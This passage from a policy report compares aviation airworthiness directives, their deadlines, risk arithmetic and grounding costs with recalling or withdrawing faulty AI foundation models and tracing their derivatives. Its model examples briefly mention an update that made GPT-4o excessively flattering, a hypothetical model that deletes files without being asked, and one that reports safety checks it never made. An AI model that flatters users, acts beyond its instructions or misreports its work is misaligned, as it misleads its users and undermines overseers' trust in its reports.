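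Those scores somewhat overstate the problem for tracing. The lists consistently gave a model's name and version, which an order would need first, while many of the gaps concerned things like environmental impact and intended use. The tool may also have caused some of the low scores, since nearly every model received the same mark for one category. A larger difficulty is that a bill of materials lists what went into a model or product, so even a perfect one for a model would not list the products built on it. A regulator would need the lists for those products.

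### Family trees of open-weight models

With open-weight models, a regulator would also have to find the modified copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent that each publisher had declared. One tree began with a language model from IBM's Granite family and contained 146 derivatives over five generations. Five of the IBM model's eighteen direct descendants were fine-tuned versions. The rest were quantized, meaning that someone had stored the weights less precisely so that the model could run on smaller computers. All the later generations descended from two of the eighteen.

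An order that named only IBM's model and its direct descendants would miss most of this family. People also use more distant descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models two or more modifications away from the original.

Documentation tends to shrink when one model is derived from another. Laufer and colleagues found that about 67% of models had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model and its limits. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that marked them as automatically generated. The license changed in 15% of parent-child pairs, often from a restrictive one to a permissive one, and sometimes apparently against the original terms. If publishers drop legal conditions they were supposed to pass on, they could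 easily drop a safety warning from the original model's page too.

Some models can be traced into finished software. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the full names of Hugging Face models. They then analyzed the code to exclude applications that mentioned a model without loading it, which left 167,959. A regulator could repeat this search within days of finding a fault, but it would cover only public Python code, not the private software of a bank or hospital.

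The notices inside applications would help much less. Even when a model came with a complete license and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Missing declarations also limit studies of training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) could include only models that declared their data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

If a publisher has not declared a model's parent, or has declared a false one, the weights can provide evidence of the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats each model's weights as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the point. Two companies that fine-tune the same parent for different purposes usually move it in nearly unrelated directions, so the lines from the parent to its two children form a wide angle. The angle at either child, between the lines to the parent and to the other child,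 is narrower. If the two changes are equally large and perpendicular, the angle is 90 degrees at the parent and 45 degrees at either child.

To decide which of two related models came first, Li and colleagues add a third from the same family and pick the one with the wider angle. This gave the right answer in 95.3% of decisions across 176 language models from 16 families. They took the right answers from Hugging Face's labels, so errors in those labels would also affect the score. The test requires access to the weights and works only on models already known to be related. To identify related models, they tried another group's method, which uses only a model's outputs. It found 91% of the related pairs, and 99% of the pairs it identified were truly related.

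These tests could check a suspicious model as Safran checked the airline's certificate, but they cannot find a copy that nobody has submitted for testing. They may also struggle with distillation, which Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* places at the far end of its scale of modifications. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and it could learn the larger model's fault even though Li and colleagues' method could not compare their weights.

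Hacker and Holweg recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. This would help a regulator list a model's derivatives in a halt order, but the regulator would still need another way to reach the products and their operators.

### The minimum record

Each company could keep a short record, adapted from aviation records, for every product that uses a foundation model. No regulator requires the following combination.

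| Entry | Closest aviation equivalent | Use in an order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name and exact version | Part and serial number | Separates affected versions from sound ones |
| Parent model and type of modification | Record of repairs and alterations | Reaches fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models |
| Product, operator and emergency contact | Aircraft registration | Gets the order to someone who can act on it |
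| Immediate supplier of the model | Seller and release certificate | Lets investigators compare both sides' records |
| Dates of use, including use as a fallback | Maintenance entry for an installation | Identifies products that used the model while it was faulty |
| Orders received and action taken | Directive status under section 91.417 | Shows whether the product complies |

For downloaded weights, the version entry should include a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file's contents and changes if they do. Two companies could then confirm that they have the same copy even if one has renamed it. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its hash, so the record also needs to name the parent model. Users of a hosted model can't compute a hash of its weights and would have to rely on the host for the exact version.

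Operators should record which models their products use, and suppliers should keep a list of their direct customers. A central register of every product would be expensive, soon out of date and useful to attackers looking for products with a known weakness. The FAA manages without such a register for aircraft parts. But aircraft owners face inspections and can lose the right to fly, whereas a small company running a downloaded model may never deal with a regulator. Mandatory records could therefore start with products whose failure or sudden shutdown could injure someone.

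Even then, some copies would belong to people who keep no records. The order would have to list the hashes of known copies and the names of known derivatives so that these people could recognize their model. It should also use the Sicma example's wording to cover the model in products including "but not limited to" those listed.

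## Choosing the required action and the deadline

Once the FAA has identified an unsafe part and described it well enough for owners to find, it has to decide what they must do and how soon. An order that is too mild lets people keep flying with a part that may fail, while one that is too severe grounds aircraft that could have flown safely until their next overhaul. The FAA usually chooses something in between and often gives owners months to comply. Because AI models don't wear out as aircraft parts do, much of the FAA's reasoning for allowing that time doesn't apply to them.

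### From an inspection to a grounding

The mildest requirement is usually an inspection. Owners keep flying and replace the part only if an inspector finds damage. The FAA can require a single inspection or repeated ones for as long as the part stays in service.

A limit on use goes further. It can ban an operation, such as certain landings near 5G transmitters, or take a piece of equipment out of use. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessments of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations* (Advisory Circular 39-8, 2003) describes an accident that began when a thrust reverser, which directs engine thrust forward to slow the airplane after landing, deployed in flight. Investigators could not readily explain why it had deployed or why the pilot then lost control, but the reversers on similar airplanes could be locked right away. Operators could later unlock them if they checked the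 system periodically, and the final remedy was to modify the system.

The FAA can also require owners to replace a part by a deadline, whether or not it shows damage. Aviation Week's *Regulators Order V2500 Compressor Blade Swaps* reports one such order, which required operators of the V2500 jet engine to install new or reworked compressor blades because of durability problems.

If a recent change caused the fault, owners can sometimes go back to the earlier version. This is quickest with software, since a mechanic can reload the old program without waiting for new parts.

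The most severe requirement is to stop flying until the work is done. In the circular, the FAA says it is "rarely necessary" to ban flying while investigators look for the cause. It reserves the ban for cases where the risk requires immediate action and nothing less burdensome would work.

A directive can combine several of these requirements, for example by allowing weeks for an inspection but no further flights with a part that fails it. FAA engineers first compare how much each option would reduce the risk. They then consider whether repair shops have the space, staff and parts, how quickly and easily operators could act, and what each option would cost. They can accept a slightly riskier option if the safest one is much harder to carry out.

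### Thresholds and grace periods

Many deadlines depend on how much use a part has had. The FAA's manual defines the compliance threshold as the point in a product's life by which the owner must act. Engineers set it well before they expect problems. If airplanes show fatigue cracks at 10,000 landings, engineers might require the first inspection before 5,000.

Some airplanes will already have passed the threshold when the directive takes effect. The FAA adds a grace period so that these airplanes aren't immediately in violation and grounded unnecessarily. One of the manual's examples requires action before 5,000 total flight hours or within 300 flight hours of the directive's effective date, whichever is later. An airplane with 3,000 hours on that date can fly until 5,000 hours, one with 4,900 until 5,200, and one with 7,000 until 7,300.

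The manual gives four factors to consider in setting a grace period:

- how urgent the danger is, balanced against the time the work takes;
- whether replacement parts are available;
- when operators normally do maintenance;
- anything else that affects their ability to comply.

The deadline's unit should match the cause of the damage. Flight cycles (normally one takeoff and landing each) or landings suit fatigue from repeated loads, such as pressurizing the cabin. Calendar time suits corrosion, which can continue while an airplane is parked. The FAA also uses calendar time when some owners fly far more than others, or when owners have to take turns because parts or repair shops are scarce. It seldom names a fixed date, because it cannot know in advance when the directive will take effect. A deadline such as "at the next major check" is too vague, since airlines schedule those checks differently.

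### How much risk is acceptable during a repair program

For engines on large airplanes, Advisory Circular 39-8 gives a method for estimating how long owners can safely take to complete the required action. The FAA still lists the circular as active but has written an undated draft replacement, *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*. The method is optional, and the FAA can issue a directive without any calculation.

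The circular defines a *risk factor* as the average number of future events expected in a given period. A *hazard ratio* is the probability that a particular failure, once it happens, will lead to an outcome of a given severity. The circular explains the calculation in words, which amount to this:

- risk factor for an outcome = expected number of failures × hazard ratio
- risk per flight = risk factor ÷ number of flights in the period

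Level 3 outcomes include substantial damage to the aircraft, an uncontrolled fire and a rapid loss of cabin pressure. Level 4 covers forced landings, serious injuries, deaths and the loss of an aircraft with people on board. Level 5 means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. The circular has these guideline values:

| | Level 3 risk factor | Level 3 risk per flight | Level 4 risk factor | Level 4 risk per flight |
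|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acceptable risk | – | 1×10⁻⁸ | – | 1×10⁻⁹ |
| Short-term acceptable risk | 1.0 | 4×10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 4×10⁻⁶ |

Each column includes all more severe outcomes. Level 5 has no separate values because the FAA and the industry had not agreed on any. The short-term values apply while operators correct the fault, and the long-term values apply afterwards. For a level 4 outcome, the FAA can tolerate a risk of up to one in 250,000 flights during the repair program but only one in a billion after it.

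These values also determine whether the FAA should consider immediate action, which can mean anything from before the next flight to within 60 days. The FAA should consider it if the fleet would exceed the short-term risk factor within 60 days, or if the risk per flight in that time would exceed the per-flight limit.

In an invented example, 400 airplanes each make five flights a day, or 2,000 in all. An engine part fails once in 500,000 flights, and a quarter of its failures cause a level 4 outcome. The risk per flight is one in two million, or 5×10⁻⁷, well below the limit. In 60 days the fleet makes 120,000 flights, so the expected number of failures is 0.24 and the level 4 risk factor is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, which is also below the limit. Even if half the failures reached level 3, the level 3 risk factor would be 0.12, against a limit of 1.0.

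If nobody repaired anything, the level 4 risk factor would reach 0.1 after 200,000 flights, or 100 days. A deadline of 100 days would therefore stay within the guideline even if all owners waited until the last day. If they repaired their airplanes at a steady pace instead, the average airplane would fly unrepaired for half the period, and the deadline could be 200 days. With 800 airplanes, the risk per flight would be the same, but there would be twice as many flights a day. The fleet would then reach the limit in 50 days if nobody acted, and the FAA would have to consider immediate action.

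One of the circular's examples shows how long a dangerous part can stay in service. A compressor disk breaks because the factory did not coat it properly, and 433 disks of the same kind may have the same fault. Engineers predict 1.3 more fractures if all the disks stay in use until retirement. They expect 40% of fractures to cause a level 4 outcome, which makes 0.52 level 4 events, far too many. But the risk per flight is only 4.8×10⁻⁷, so the disks can keep flying while the manufacturer plans replacements. Under its plan, operators replace each disk at the engine's next shop visit, and disks with more than 10,000 cycles must come out within another 2,000 cycles. This cuts the forecast to 0.07 level 4 events, and the last suspect disk leaves service after four and a half years.

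A forecast of 0.1 level 4 events still means a 9.5% chance of at least one. If seven separate faults in a fleet each reached that limit over its lifetime, the chance would be about 50%. The FAA therefore tells engineers to treat the values as upper limits and to include any reasonable action that would reduce the risk further, rather than search for the most lenient program that passes.

### Fan blades on the CFM56-7B

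On April 17, 2018, a fan blade broke off in an engine of Southwest Airlines flight 1380, a Boeing 737-700. Pieces of the engine's cowling struck the fuselage, a window came out and one passenger died. The engine was a CFM56-7B, which powers every Boeing 737 Next Generation airplane. US accident investigators traced the failure to a fatigue crack in the blade's dovetail, the root that holds it in the fan disk (De Vries, 2026, *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades*). The crack had probably formed before a 2012 overhaul, when the inspection missed it.

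The FAA issued an emergency directive three days after the accident and later published it in the Federal Register (2018). It applied only to engines with at least 30,000 flight cycles, an estimated 532 of them on US-registered airplanes. Operators had 20 days to use ultrasound to inspect the dovetails of all 24 fan blades in each engine. If they found a crack, they had to remove the blade before flying again. The inspection cost about $170 per engine.

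The rest of the fleet had more time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2018), which took effect on May 14, required initial and repeat inspections on all CFM56-7B engines. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the initial inspection was due before a blade reached 20,000 cycles or within 113 days, whichever was later. Owners who didn't know how many cycles a blade had flown also had 113 days.

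These deadlines soon became stricter. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA, EASA Order More Frequent CFM56-7B Fan Blade Inspections* (2018) reports that in October the interval between inspections fell from 3,000 cycles to 1,600. The FAA then required the first inspection sooner because of further analysis by the manufacturer.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, had ordered a one-time inspection of some blades after an earlier failure, before the Southwest accident. By the end of January 2019 it had issued four more directives, each stricter than the last. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) repeats the schedule that most of these engines have followed since then:

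- blades with up to 16,000 cycles needed an inspection before they passed 17,000;
- blades with between 16,000 and 20,000 cycles could fly another 1,000, but not past 20,000;
- blades with 20,000 or more, or an unknown number, needed an inspection before the next flight.

The middle group had a grace period, but the oldest blades did not.

In July 2026, both agencies proposed inspecting a larger area of each dovetail, because new analysis showed that the existing procedure might miss some cracks. De Vries reports that the FAA's proposal covers an estimated 4,553 engines on US-registered airplanes, at $340 each. It keeps the first inspection at 17,000 cycles, with repeats every 1,600 cycles after that. EASA's proposal includes no permanent fix that would end the inspections.

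Neither proposal was binding when the agencies published it. EASA accepted comments until August 27, and AviationPros' *FAA Proposes New AD Mandating CFM56-7B Fan Blade Inspections and Repair* (2026) gives August 31 as the FAA's closing date. The headline of Corry's *United States FAA mandates expanded CFM56 fan blade inspection programme* (2026) overstates the FAA's action, which the article describes as a proposal. CFM told Corry that the proposal matched what it already recommended to operators, and many operators may therefore have changed their inspections without waiting for the proposal to become binding.

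The proposals came soon after another CFM56-7B failed, on a Malta Air 737-800 on July 10. Debris broke a window, and a passenger went partly through the opening before crew and other passengers pulled him back. The FAA said it had no factual information connecting this failure with the cracks, and CFM had already been preparing the new instructions. Even so, the FAA shortened the comment period from 45 days to 30, partly because of the failure.

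### Older software for the Airbus A320

A case from November 2025 is a closer parallel to AI because the fault was in software. On October 30, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. Several people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in elevator and aileron computers running a recent software version. These computers help control the airplane's pitch and roll.

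On November 28, EASA issued an emergency directive for A320-family airplanes with the affected computer, which Airbus numbered at about 6,000. After the end of the next day, an airplane could not carry passengers until its computer was free of the fault. On most of the airplanes, mechanics reloaded the previous software in two or three hours. Some older airplanes needed new hardware, which took longer. By December 1, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 airplanes still needed the work.

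New airplanes got no extra time, because every copy of the software had the same weakness. Such a severe order was practical because a quick remedy already existed. If Airbus had needed three months to write new software, EASA would have had a much harder choice between grounding 6,000 airplanes and finding a way to limit the danger in flight.

### ECi cylinders and the risk of early removal

An order can also create a new danger. In August 2016, the FAA ordered the removal of certain piston engine cylinders made by Engine Components International (ECi), which owners had installed as replacement parts on Continental's 520 and 550 series engines. Some cylinder heads had cracked, and some had separated from the barrel, which could make an engine fail in flight. The FAA phased the removals by how many hours each cylinder had been in service.

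Many owners and mechanics had objected that removing cylinders early could cause failures. To remove cylinders, a mechanic has to loosen bolts that also help hold the crankcase together. If the mechanic doesn't tighten those bolts correctly afterwards, the crankshaft's bearings can shift and the whole engine can fail. On this view, it was safer to leave in place the many cylinders that would have lasted until the next overhaul.

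The FAA disagreed and kept the removal requirement. It regarded replacing cylinders as ordinary maintenance that mechanics can do safely if they follow the instructions.

The objection was about how often the work goes wrong, which that answer doesn't address. Suppose a part has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing dangerously before the next overhaul, and replacing it early has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally dangerous failure. Replacing 10,000 parts would prevent five failures and cause one. If mechanics made the dangerous mistake once in 1,000 replacements, the work would cause ten failures and still prevent only five. Advisory Circular 39-8, which covers larger airplanes, tells engineers to watch for harmful side effects of a remedy. It also notes many cases in which the same maintenance error shut down several engines on one airplane.

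### Matching actions to an AI model

Each of these actions has a rough equivalent for a foundation model. The pairings below are this report's own.

| Action on an aircraft | Action on a model | When it makes sense | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, and replace parts that fail | Add safeguards that check requests and answers | Software or staff can recognize the fault as it occurs | They keep running but refuse or delay some requests |
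| Limit use | Disable functions, such as running code or deleting files | The harm depends on those functions | They lose some features |
| Replace by a deadline | Move products to another model by a deadline | The risk is tolerable for now | They keep running during the move |
| Return to an earlier version | Restore the previous version of the model | A recent update introduced the fault | They keep running, perhaps less well |
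| Stop before further flight | Withdraw the model | Nothing milder works | They stop unless they have a fallback model |

Inspection changes the most when the approach moves from aircraft parts to models. Inspecting fan blades separates cracked blades from sound ones, but copies of a model are identical, so testing one tests them all. The useful check is on each request or answer, because the same model may give 10,000 good answers and one dangerous one. A company that hosts a model can add this check once for all its customers. With an open-weight model, every operator would have to add it, and some would not.

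Disabling a function can give investigators time to understand the fault, as locking the thrust reversers did. If a model sometimes deletes files without being asked, the host can block deletions immediately and investigate afterwards. This works poorly when the model's answers are the danger, since answering questions is the function people use most.

AI companies have already gone back to earlier versions of their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the update had made it excessively flattering. Restoring the earlier version took about a day. But an earlier version may have weaknesses that the update had fixed, and a regulator should test for those before ordering everyone to use it. The developer must also still have the old version and enough computers to run it.

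Full withdrawal is sometimes the only safe choice, for instance when the model gives dangerous help to attackers and every safeguard tried so far has failed. A deadline for replacement better suits a fault that causes occasional errors in products people can supervise. The Pentagon's 2026 order to remove Anthropic's model Claude, for example, set a deadline of 180 days.

### Why wear is a poor guide for AI

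Newer parts can have extra time because the chance of a fatigue crack grows with use. Another example in the circular involves pump wires in the fuel tanks of about 3,000 airplanes. The insulation wears through with age, and a bare wire could ignite the fuel. If operators inspect and repair the 126 oldest airplanes, about 4% of the fleet, within 20 days, they reduce the risk by more than 40%. Most of the others can safely wait much longer, and the newest don't need an inspection for years.

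A regulator could not use a threshold in hours or requests to separate safe copies of a model from unsafe ones. A copy installed this morning has the same fault as one that has run for two years, and neither becomes more dangerous with use.

Products that share a foundation model may also fail together. The circular's arithmetic gives a good idea of both the average number of failures and the likely range when airplanes fail independently. If 1,000 products each have a 0.1% chance of failing this month, and they fail independently, the average is one failure and more than ten would be extraordinarily unlikely. But if they share a model and all fail when someone discovers a single trick, there may be a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. The average is still one, but a regulator that plans for one failure will be unprepared for 1,000.

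Aviation has a version of this problem, which the circular calls a common mode failure. For example, contaminated fuel can stop every engine on an airplane. If new parts tend to fail early, operators can mix old and new engines on the same airplane so that both are less likely to fail on the same flight. Similarly, a company could use one developer's model to check the work of another's, because two copies of the same model are more likely to miss the same error.

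Attackers make the difference larger. Metal doesn't crack faster because the FAA has published a directive, but people can start exploiting a model's fault as soon as they learn of it. A year without incidents may only mean that nobody had found the fault yet. The FAA wants engineers to check their risk estimates against past failures, and an attacker can suddenly make that record useless. A long grace period would leave products exposed in the weeks after a public order, which could be the most dangerous.

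A regulator could reduce this problem by warning the developer and host privately and letting them add a safeguard before it publishes the order. The order could describe the harm without explaining how to cause it. But the warning would not stay secret for long if thousands of companies had to act on it.

The FAA's method still works reasonably well for accidental faults. Suppose the model that sometimes reports safety checks it never made does this once in 10,000 tasks, and one false report in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. At 50,000 tasks a day, the expected number of injuries is 0.005 per day, or 0.1 after 20 days. If a new safeguard catches 90% of the false reports, reaching 0.1 takes 200 days. No regulator has decided that 0.1 is acceptable for AI, but the calculation shows how an added safeguard can justify a longer deadline.

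The hazard ratio also remains useful because the same failure can have different consequences in different places. According to the circular, losing an engine from a wing may not have the same effect as losing one from the tail. A model's wrong answer does little harm in a trivia game but could kill someone in a hospital's dosing software. An AI regulator could set deadlines by what a product does instead of by how long it has used the model.

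### Which reasons for extra time still apply

Of the FAA's four factors, the first applies best to foundation models. Some products need time to switch models. A hospital, for example, may have to choose another model, test it on past cases and train its staff. The regulator would have to balance that time against the danger, including the chance that attackers will also use the time.

Replacements are easier to supply for models than for aircraft parts in one way, because nobody has to manufacture another copy of a model. But the replacement model needs computers to run on, and its host may not have enough if many customers switch at once. For an unusual task, there may be no good substitute.

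Maintenance schedules are a weak reason to allow a later deadline for foundation models, because a host can change a model overnight, while an airplane has to go to a hangar. A company's preference for updating its software every quarter should not delay an urgent order. The exceptions are products that need formal approval or extensive testing before any change, such as some medical software.

The best of the other reasons for delay is the ECi owners' argument that a rushed change can do more harm than the fault it removes. If an ambulance service switches overnight to a new model but keeps instructions written for the old one, the new model may misread calls that the old one handled well. The regulator should compare the errors the switch would prevent with those it would cause, using tests of the actual product where it can. An operator who asks for extra time for this reason should have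 to show the test results, and should keep any available safeguard on the old model until the change is complete.

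## Estimating how many dependent products will stop

A regulator choosing a deadline needs to know how much will stop when it passes. The number of faulty parts is a poor guide, because an aircraft with a faulty engine can keep flying if its airline has a spare, and a product built on a halted model can keep running if its maker has another model ready. How much stops depends largely on how many substitutes exist and how long it takes to get more. The best recent evidence from aviation comes from the contaminated metal in some Pratt & Whitney jet engines, which was the main reason that more than a quarter of the airplanes with one family of engines were out of service in March 2025.

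### Contaminated metal in Pratt & Whitney engines

The blades of a jet engine sit on heavy disks, also called hubs, that spin at high speed. If a disk breaks, the engine's casing may not hold the pieces. Pratt & Whitney uses disks made from powdered metal, and contamination in the powder can leave a weak spot where a crack starts.

The problem first appeared on March 18, 2020, when a turbine disk in an Airbus A321's V2500 engine broke and threw debris through the cowling. An investigation traced the failure to the way the disk had been manufactured, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2023). Pratt & Whitney then found the same weakness in disks for a newer engine, the PW1100G, which belongs to the geared turbofan (GTF) family and powers many Airbus A320neo airplanes.

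The FAA issued five directives in four years:

| Directive | New finding | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020-07-51 (March 2020) | A V2500 turbine disk had broken | Remove certain V2500 disks |
| 2021-19-10 (September 2021) | Some PW1100G disks had the same weakness | Remove those disks |
| 2022-19-15 (October 2022) | So did another group of PW1100G disks | Inspect them with ultrasound and replace any that fail |
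| 2023-16-07 (August 2023) | Some disks could fail much earlier than expected | Inspect listed disks within 30 days |
| 2024-05-11 (March 2024) | The risk extended to more parts made from the same powder | Inspect four kinds of part and replace five kinds early |

The fourth directive followed an aborted takeoff on December 24, 2022, when a compressor rotor in an A320neo's engine broke. After reviewing its production records and earlier analysis, Pratt & Whitney told operators in August 2023 to take certain engines out of service by September 15 for inspection. The FAA made the inspections mandatory and added a related engine, the PW1400G. AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections* identifies the PW1400G as an engine for the Russian MC-21, which had not yet entered commercial service.

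That directive affected an estimated 20 engines on US-registered airplanes. Seven months later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024) put the number at 430. The new directive covered parts made from powder produced between November 2015 and September 2021. As with Lycoming's piston pins, it counted parts of unknown date as affected, unless Pratt & Whitney had listed them as sound. An estimate of the disruption based only on the August 2023 directive would have been far too low.

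Operators had to remove parts that were already past the new limits within 100 flight cycles, or about a month of normal flying. Vietnam Airlines asked for more time for engines that were only slightly over the limits, and the FAA refused. The agency had already withdrawn its first proposal because an error in the deadlines would have left some disks in service much too long.

### Airplanes without engines

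Forecasts of how many engines would need to be removed varied. AirInsight reported in August 2023 that Pratt & Whitney had scheduled 200 inspections for September and might need another 1,000 in 2024. Hartford Business Journal's *Engine issues cost Pratt & Whitney $5.4B in 3Q* later reported a forecast from RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, of 600 to 700 early removals over the next few years. The lower figure may exclude engines already due for shop visits.

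On an earnings call published by MarketBeat, RTX's chief executive, Christopher Calio, said that the share of parts failing inspection was below the 1% the company had expected. But nobody could identify the bad parts without opening the engines, so a great many sound engines also spent months in the shop.

*Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA and the consulting firm Emerton, counts the airplanes this left without engines. In March 2025, 648 of the 2,344 GTF-powered airplanes (28%) were in long-term storage. By July the number in storage had fallen to 560. These totals include Airbus A220s and Embraer E2 jets, which use the PW1500G and PW1900G engines from the same family.

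The totals also include airplanes stored for any other technical reason, and the GTF had many other problems, such as corrosion, oil leaks and cracked blades. Even without the powder inspections, these engines were lasting only 5,000 to 6,000 flights between shop visits, whereas a mature engine on this kind of airplane typically lasts 15,000 to 20,000. IATA and Emerton still call the powder the main cause, a judgment they attribute to the manufacturer.

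Airlines found substitutes where they could. The Indian airline IndiGo kept 14 older airplanes in service, extended the leases on 36 others and arranged to lease 11 more. Wizz Air cut its capacity by at least 10% in 2023. *Solving the supply chain issue*, Fox's 2026 presentation for IATA, describes how SWISS dismantled two A220s less than ten years old so that their engines and parts could keep its other A220s flying.

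At least one airline, the Indian low-cost carrier Go First, blamed Pratt & Whitney for its collapse. It filed for insolvency in May 2023 with about half its fleet grounded, and Pratt & Whitney disputed its account. The filing came two months before Pratt & Whitney disclosed the wider powder problem, so Go First's case was mainly about the engine's other faults. In October 2026, *RTX hebt Jahresprognose erneut an*, from the German news site airliners.de, reported that a customer's insolvency had hurt RTX's results, but that alone doesn't show that engines caused the insolvency.

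Pratt & Whitney took a $5.4 billion charge for the engines in the third quarter of 2023, which pushed it to an operating loss of $2.4 billion. Airlines have received compensation, but not always enough. BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026) reports that engine problems at one point made up to 20% of Air New Zealand's fleet unavailable, and that compensation covered only part of the extra cost.

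Groundings linked to GTF engines fell by 25% in the first half of 2026. MTU Aero Engines, which has an 18% share in the GTF program, told FlightGlobal that the plan for the fleet was on track. The costs will last longer than the groundings. Air New Zealand's chief executive expected the airline to need another 12 to 18 months to end its extra leases.

### From engines in the shop to airplanes on the ground

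Some simple arithmetic connects removals to groundings. If engines enter and leave repair shops at a steady rate, then:

- engines in the shop = engines removed per month × months per repair
- engines short = engines in the shop − spare engines

Suppose airlines fly 1,000 twin-engine airplanes and own 150 spare engines. They remove 40 engines a month, and each repair takes ten months. At that rate, 400 engines will be in the shop, and the airlines will be 250 short even after installing all their spares.

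Between 125 and 250 airplanes will then stop. If each is missing one engine, 250 stop, and each still has a good engine on its other wing. Airlines can reduce the number to as few as 125 by moving those engines to other airplanes, so that every stopped airplane is missing both. In practice, a good engine may be the wrong version or belong to another airline. IATA and Emerton convert 648 stored airplanes into 1,296 engines, which assumes that every airplane lacked both, so the real shortage could have been much smaller.

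The shortage also takes time to appear. In this example the spares last almost four months, and no airplane stops during that time. The number of missing engines then rises by 40 a month until the tenth month, when repaired engines start to come back as fast as others leave. A regulator that checked after three months would wrongly conclude that the order had done no harm.

Longer repairs can stop many more airplanes, even if airlines remove engines at the same rate. IATA and Emerton report that a good shop should take 120 days for the powder inspection, including taking the engine apart and reassembling it, but that some cases have taken up to 300. If repairs took four months, the invented fleet would have 160 engines in the shop and be 10 engines short, so at most 10 airplanes would stop.

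Halving removals to 20 a month would also help. With ten-month repairs, airlines would be 50 engines short instead of 250. Groundings would fall by four fifths because spares would cover most of the engines out for repair. This is a good reason to spread removals over a longer period when the safety calculation allows it.

The formula fails if engines arrive faster than shops can repair them. If 40 engines arrive each month and only 30 leave, the queue grows by ten a month and repairs take longer and longer. Shops also compete for parts. Leeham News (2026) reports that Pratt & Whitney was dividing scarce material between repairs for grounded airplanes and new engines for Airbus. IATA and Emerton say that busy shops prefer large overhauls, which earn more, so an engine that needs only light work can wait a long time.

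### What the FAA's cost estimate leaves out

None of this appears in the FAA's cost estimate for the 2024 directive, which lists labor and parts. An inspection takes 80 hours at $85 an hour, or $6,800 per engine. Replacement parts cost between $56,000 and $132,000 each. The agency prorated these prices, presumably because the old parts had already used up some of their lives. The entries add up to about $152 million for US operators, or roughly $350,000 per engine.

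The FAA wrote that it had included "all known costs," but the table has no entry for a canceled flight, a leased airplane or an engine that waits months for a place in the shop. Eighty hours of labor is two weeks' work for one mechanic, but the engine may be away for 120 days or more. The estimate also covers only the United States, so it leaves out airlines such as IndiGo and Wizz Air.

Fox (2026), in a separate speech, gives an idea of the missing costs. He estimates that supply-chain problems cost airlines $11.3 billion: $4.2 billion in delayed fuel savings, $3.1 billion in extra maintenance, $2.6 billion in extra engine leasing and $1.4 billion in extra stocks of parts. The total covers the whole industry and includes late deliveries of new airplanes, so only some of it is due to Pratt & Whitney's engines. Even 2% of it would be more than the FAA's $152 million.

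Leaving out downtime does little harm when the FAA is deciding whether a disk is unsafe, because the expense of replacing a disk doesn't affect its risk of bursting. It matters more when the FAA is choosing between two deadlines that are both safe enough. For AI, an estimate of only labor and parts would be almost useless. A programmer can sometimes switch a product to another model by changing one line of code, so the FAA's method might put the cost at a few hundred dollars even if the company then had to take the product offline for a month of tests.

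### The same estimate for a model

An AI regulator could adapt the engine arithmetic, though none has done so. It would need four quantities:

- the number of products that use the model;
- the share with a *tested fallback*, meaning that the maker has recently run the product on a second model and found the results acceptable;
- the time the other makers need to choose and test a replacement;
- the spare computing capacity at other providers, including any they can add later.

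In AI, fallbacks correspond to spare engines, and testing corresponds to repair. Engines have to queue for the same few repair shops, but a maker can test its own product without waiting for other products to be tested. Makers are more likely to have to wait for capacity on the providers' computers.

Suppose 10,000 products use a hosted model, and each makes about the same number of requests. The developer shuts the model off without notice. Of the makers, 3,000 have a tested fallback, 4,000 need one week to test a replacement, 2,500 need four weeks, and 500 need 26 weeks because their products require formal approval. Other providers can take on 4,000 products immediately and 1,000 more at the end of each week. A product runs only if its maker has finished testing and a provider has room for it. These numbers are invented.

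| Time since the shutdown | Products that have passed testing | Products that providers have room for | Products stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 weeks | 9,500 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 weeks | 9,500 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 26 weeks | 10,000 | More than enough | 0 |

On the first day, the number of products that can keep running is limited by how many have tested fallbacks, but within a week it is limited by providers' spare capacity. If twice as many makers had tested fallbacks, 6,000 products would be ready to switch immediately. Providers would still have room for only 4,000, so the number stopped would fall only from 7,000 to 6,000. Airlines keep spare engines in their own warehouses, but thousands of AI companies can be counting on the same spare computers.

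Over the whole period, customers lose 32,000 product-weeks of service (one product stopped for one week is one product-week). The 500 slowest products, 5% of all products, account for 13,000 of these, or about 40%. They may also be the most important, since products that require formal approval often do work in which mistakes are dangerous. A regulator with little time should look for those products first.

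Advance notice would greatly reduce the number of products that stop. If the model stayed available for four weeks after the order, makers could test and providers could add computers before the shutdown, and only 2,000 products would stop that day. However, the faulty model would remain in use for those four weeks.

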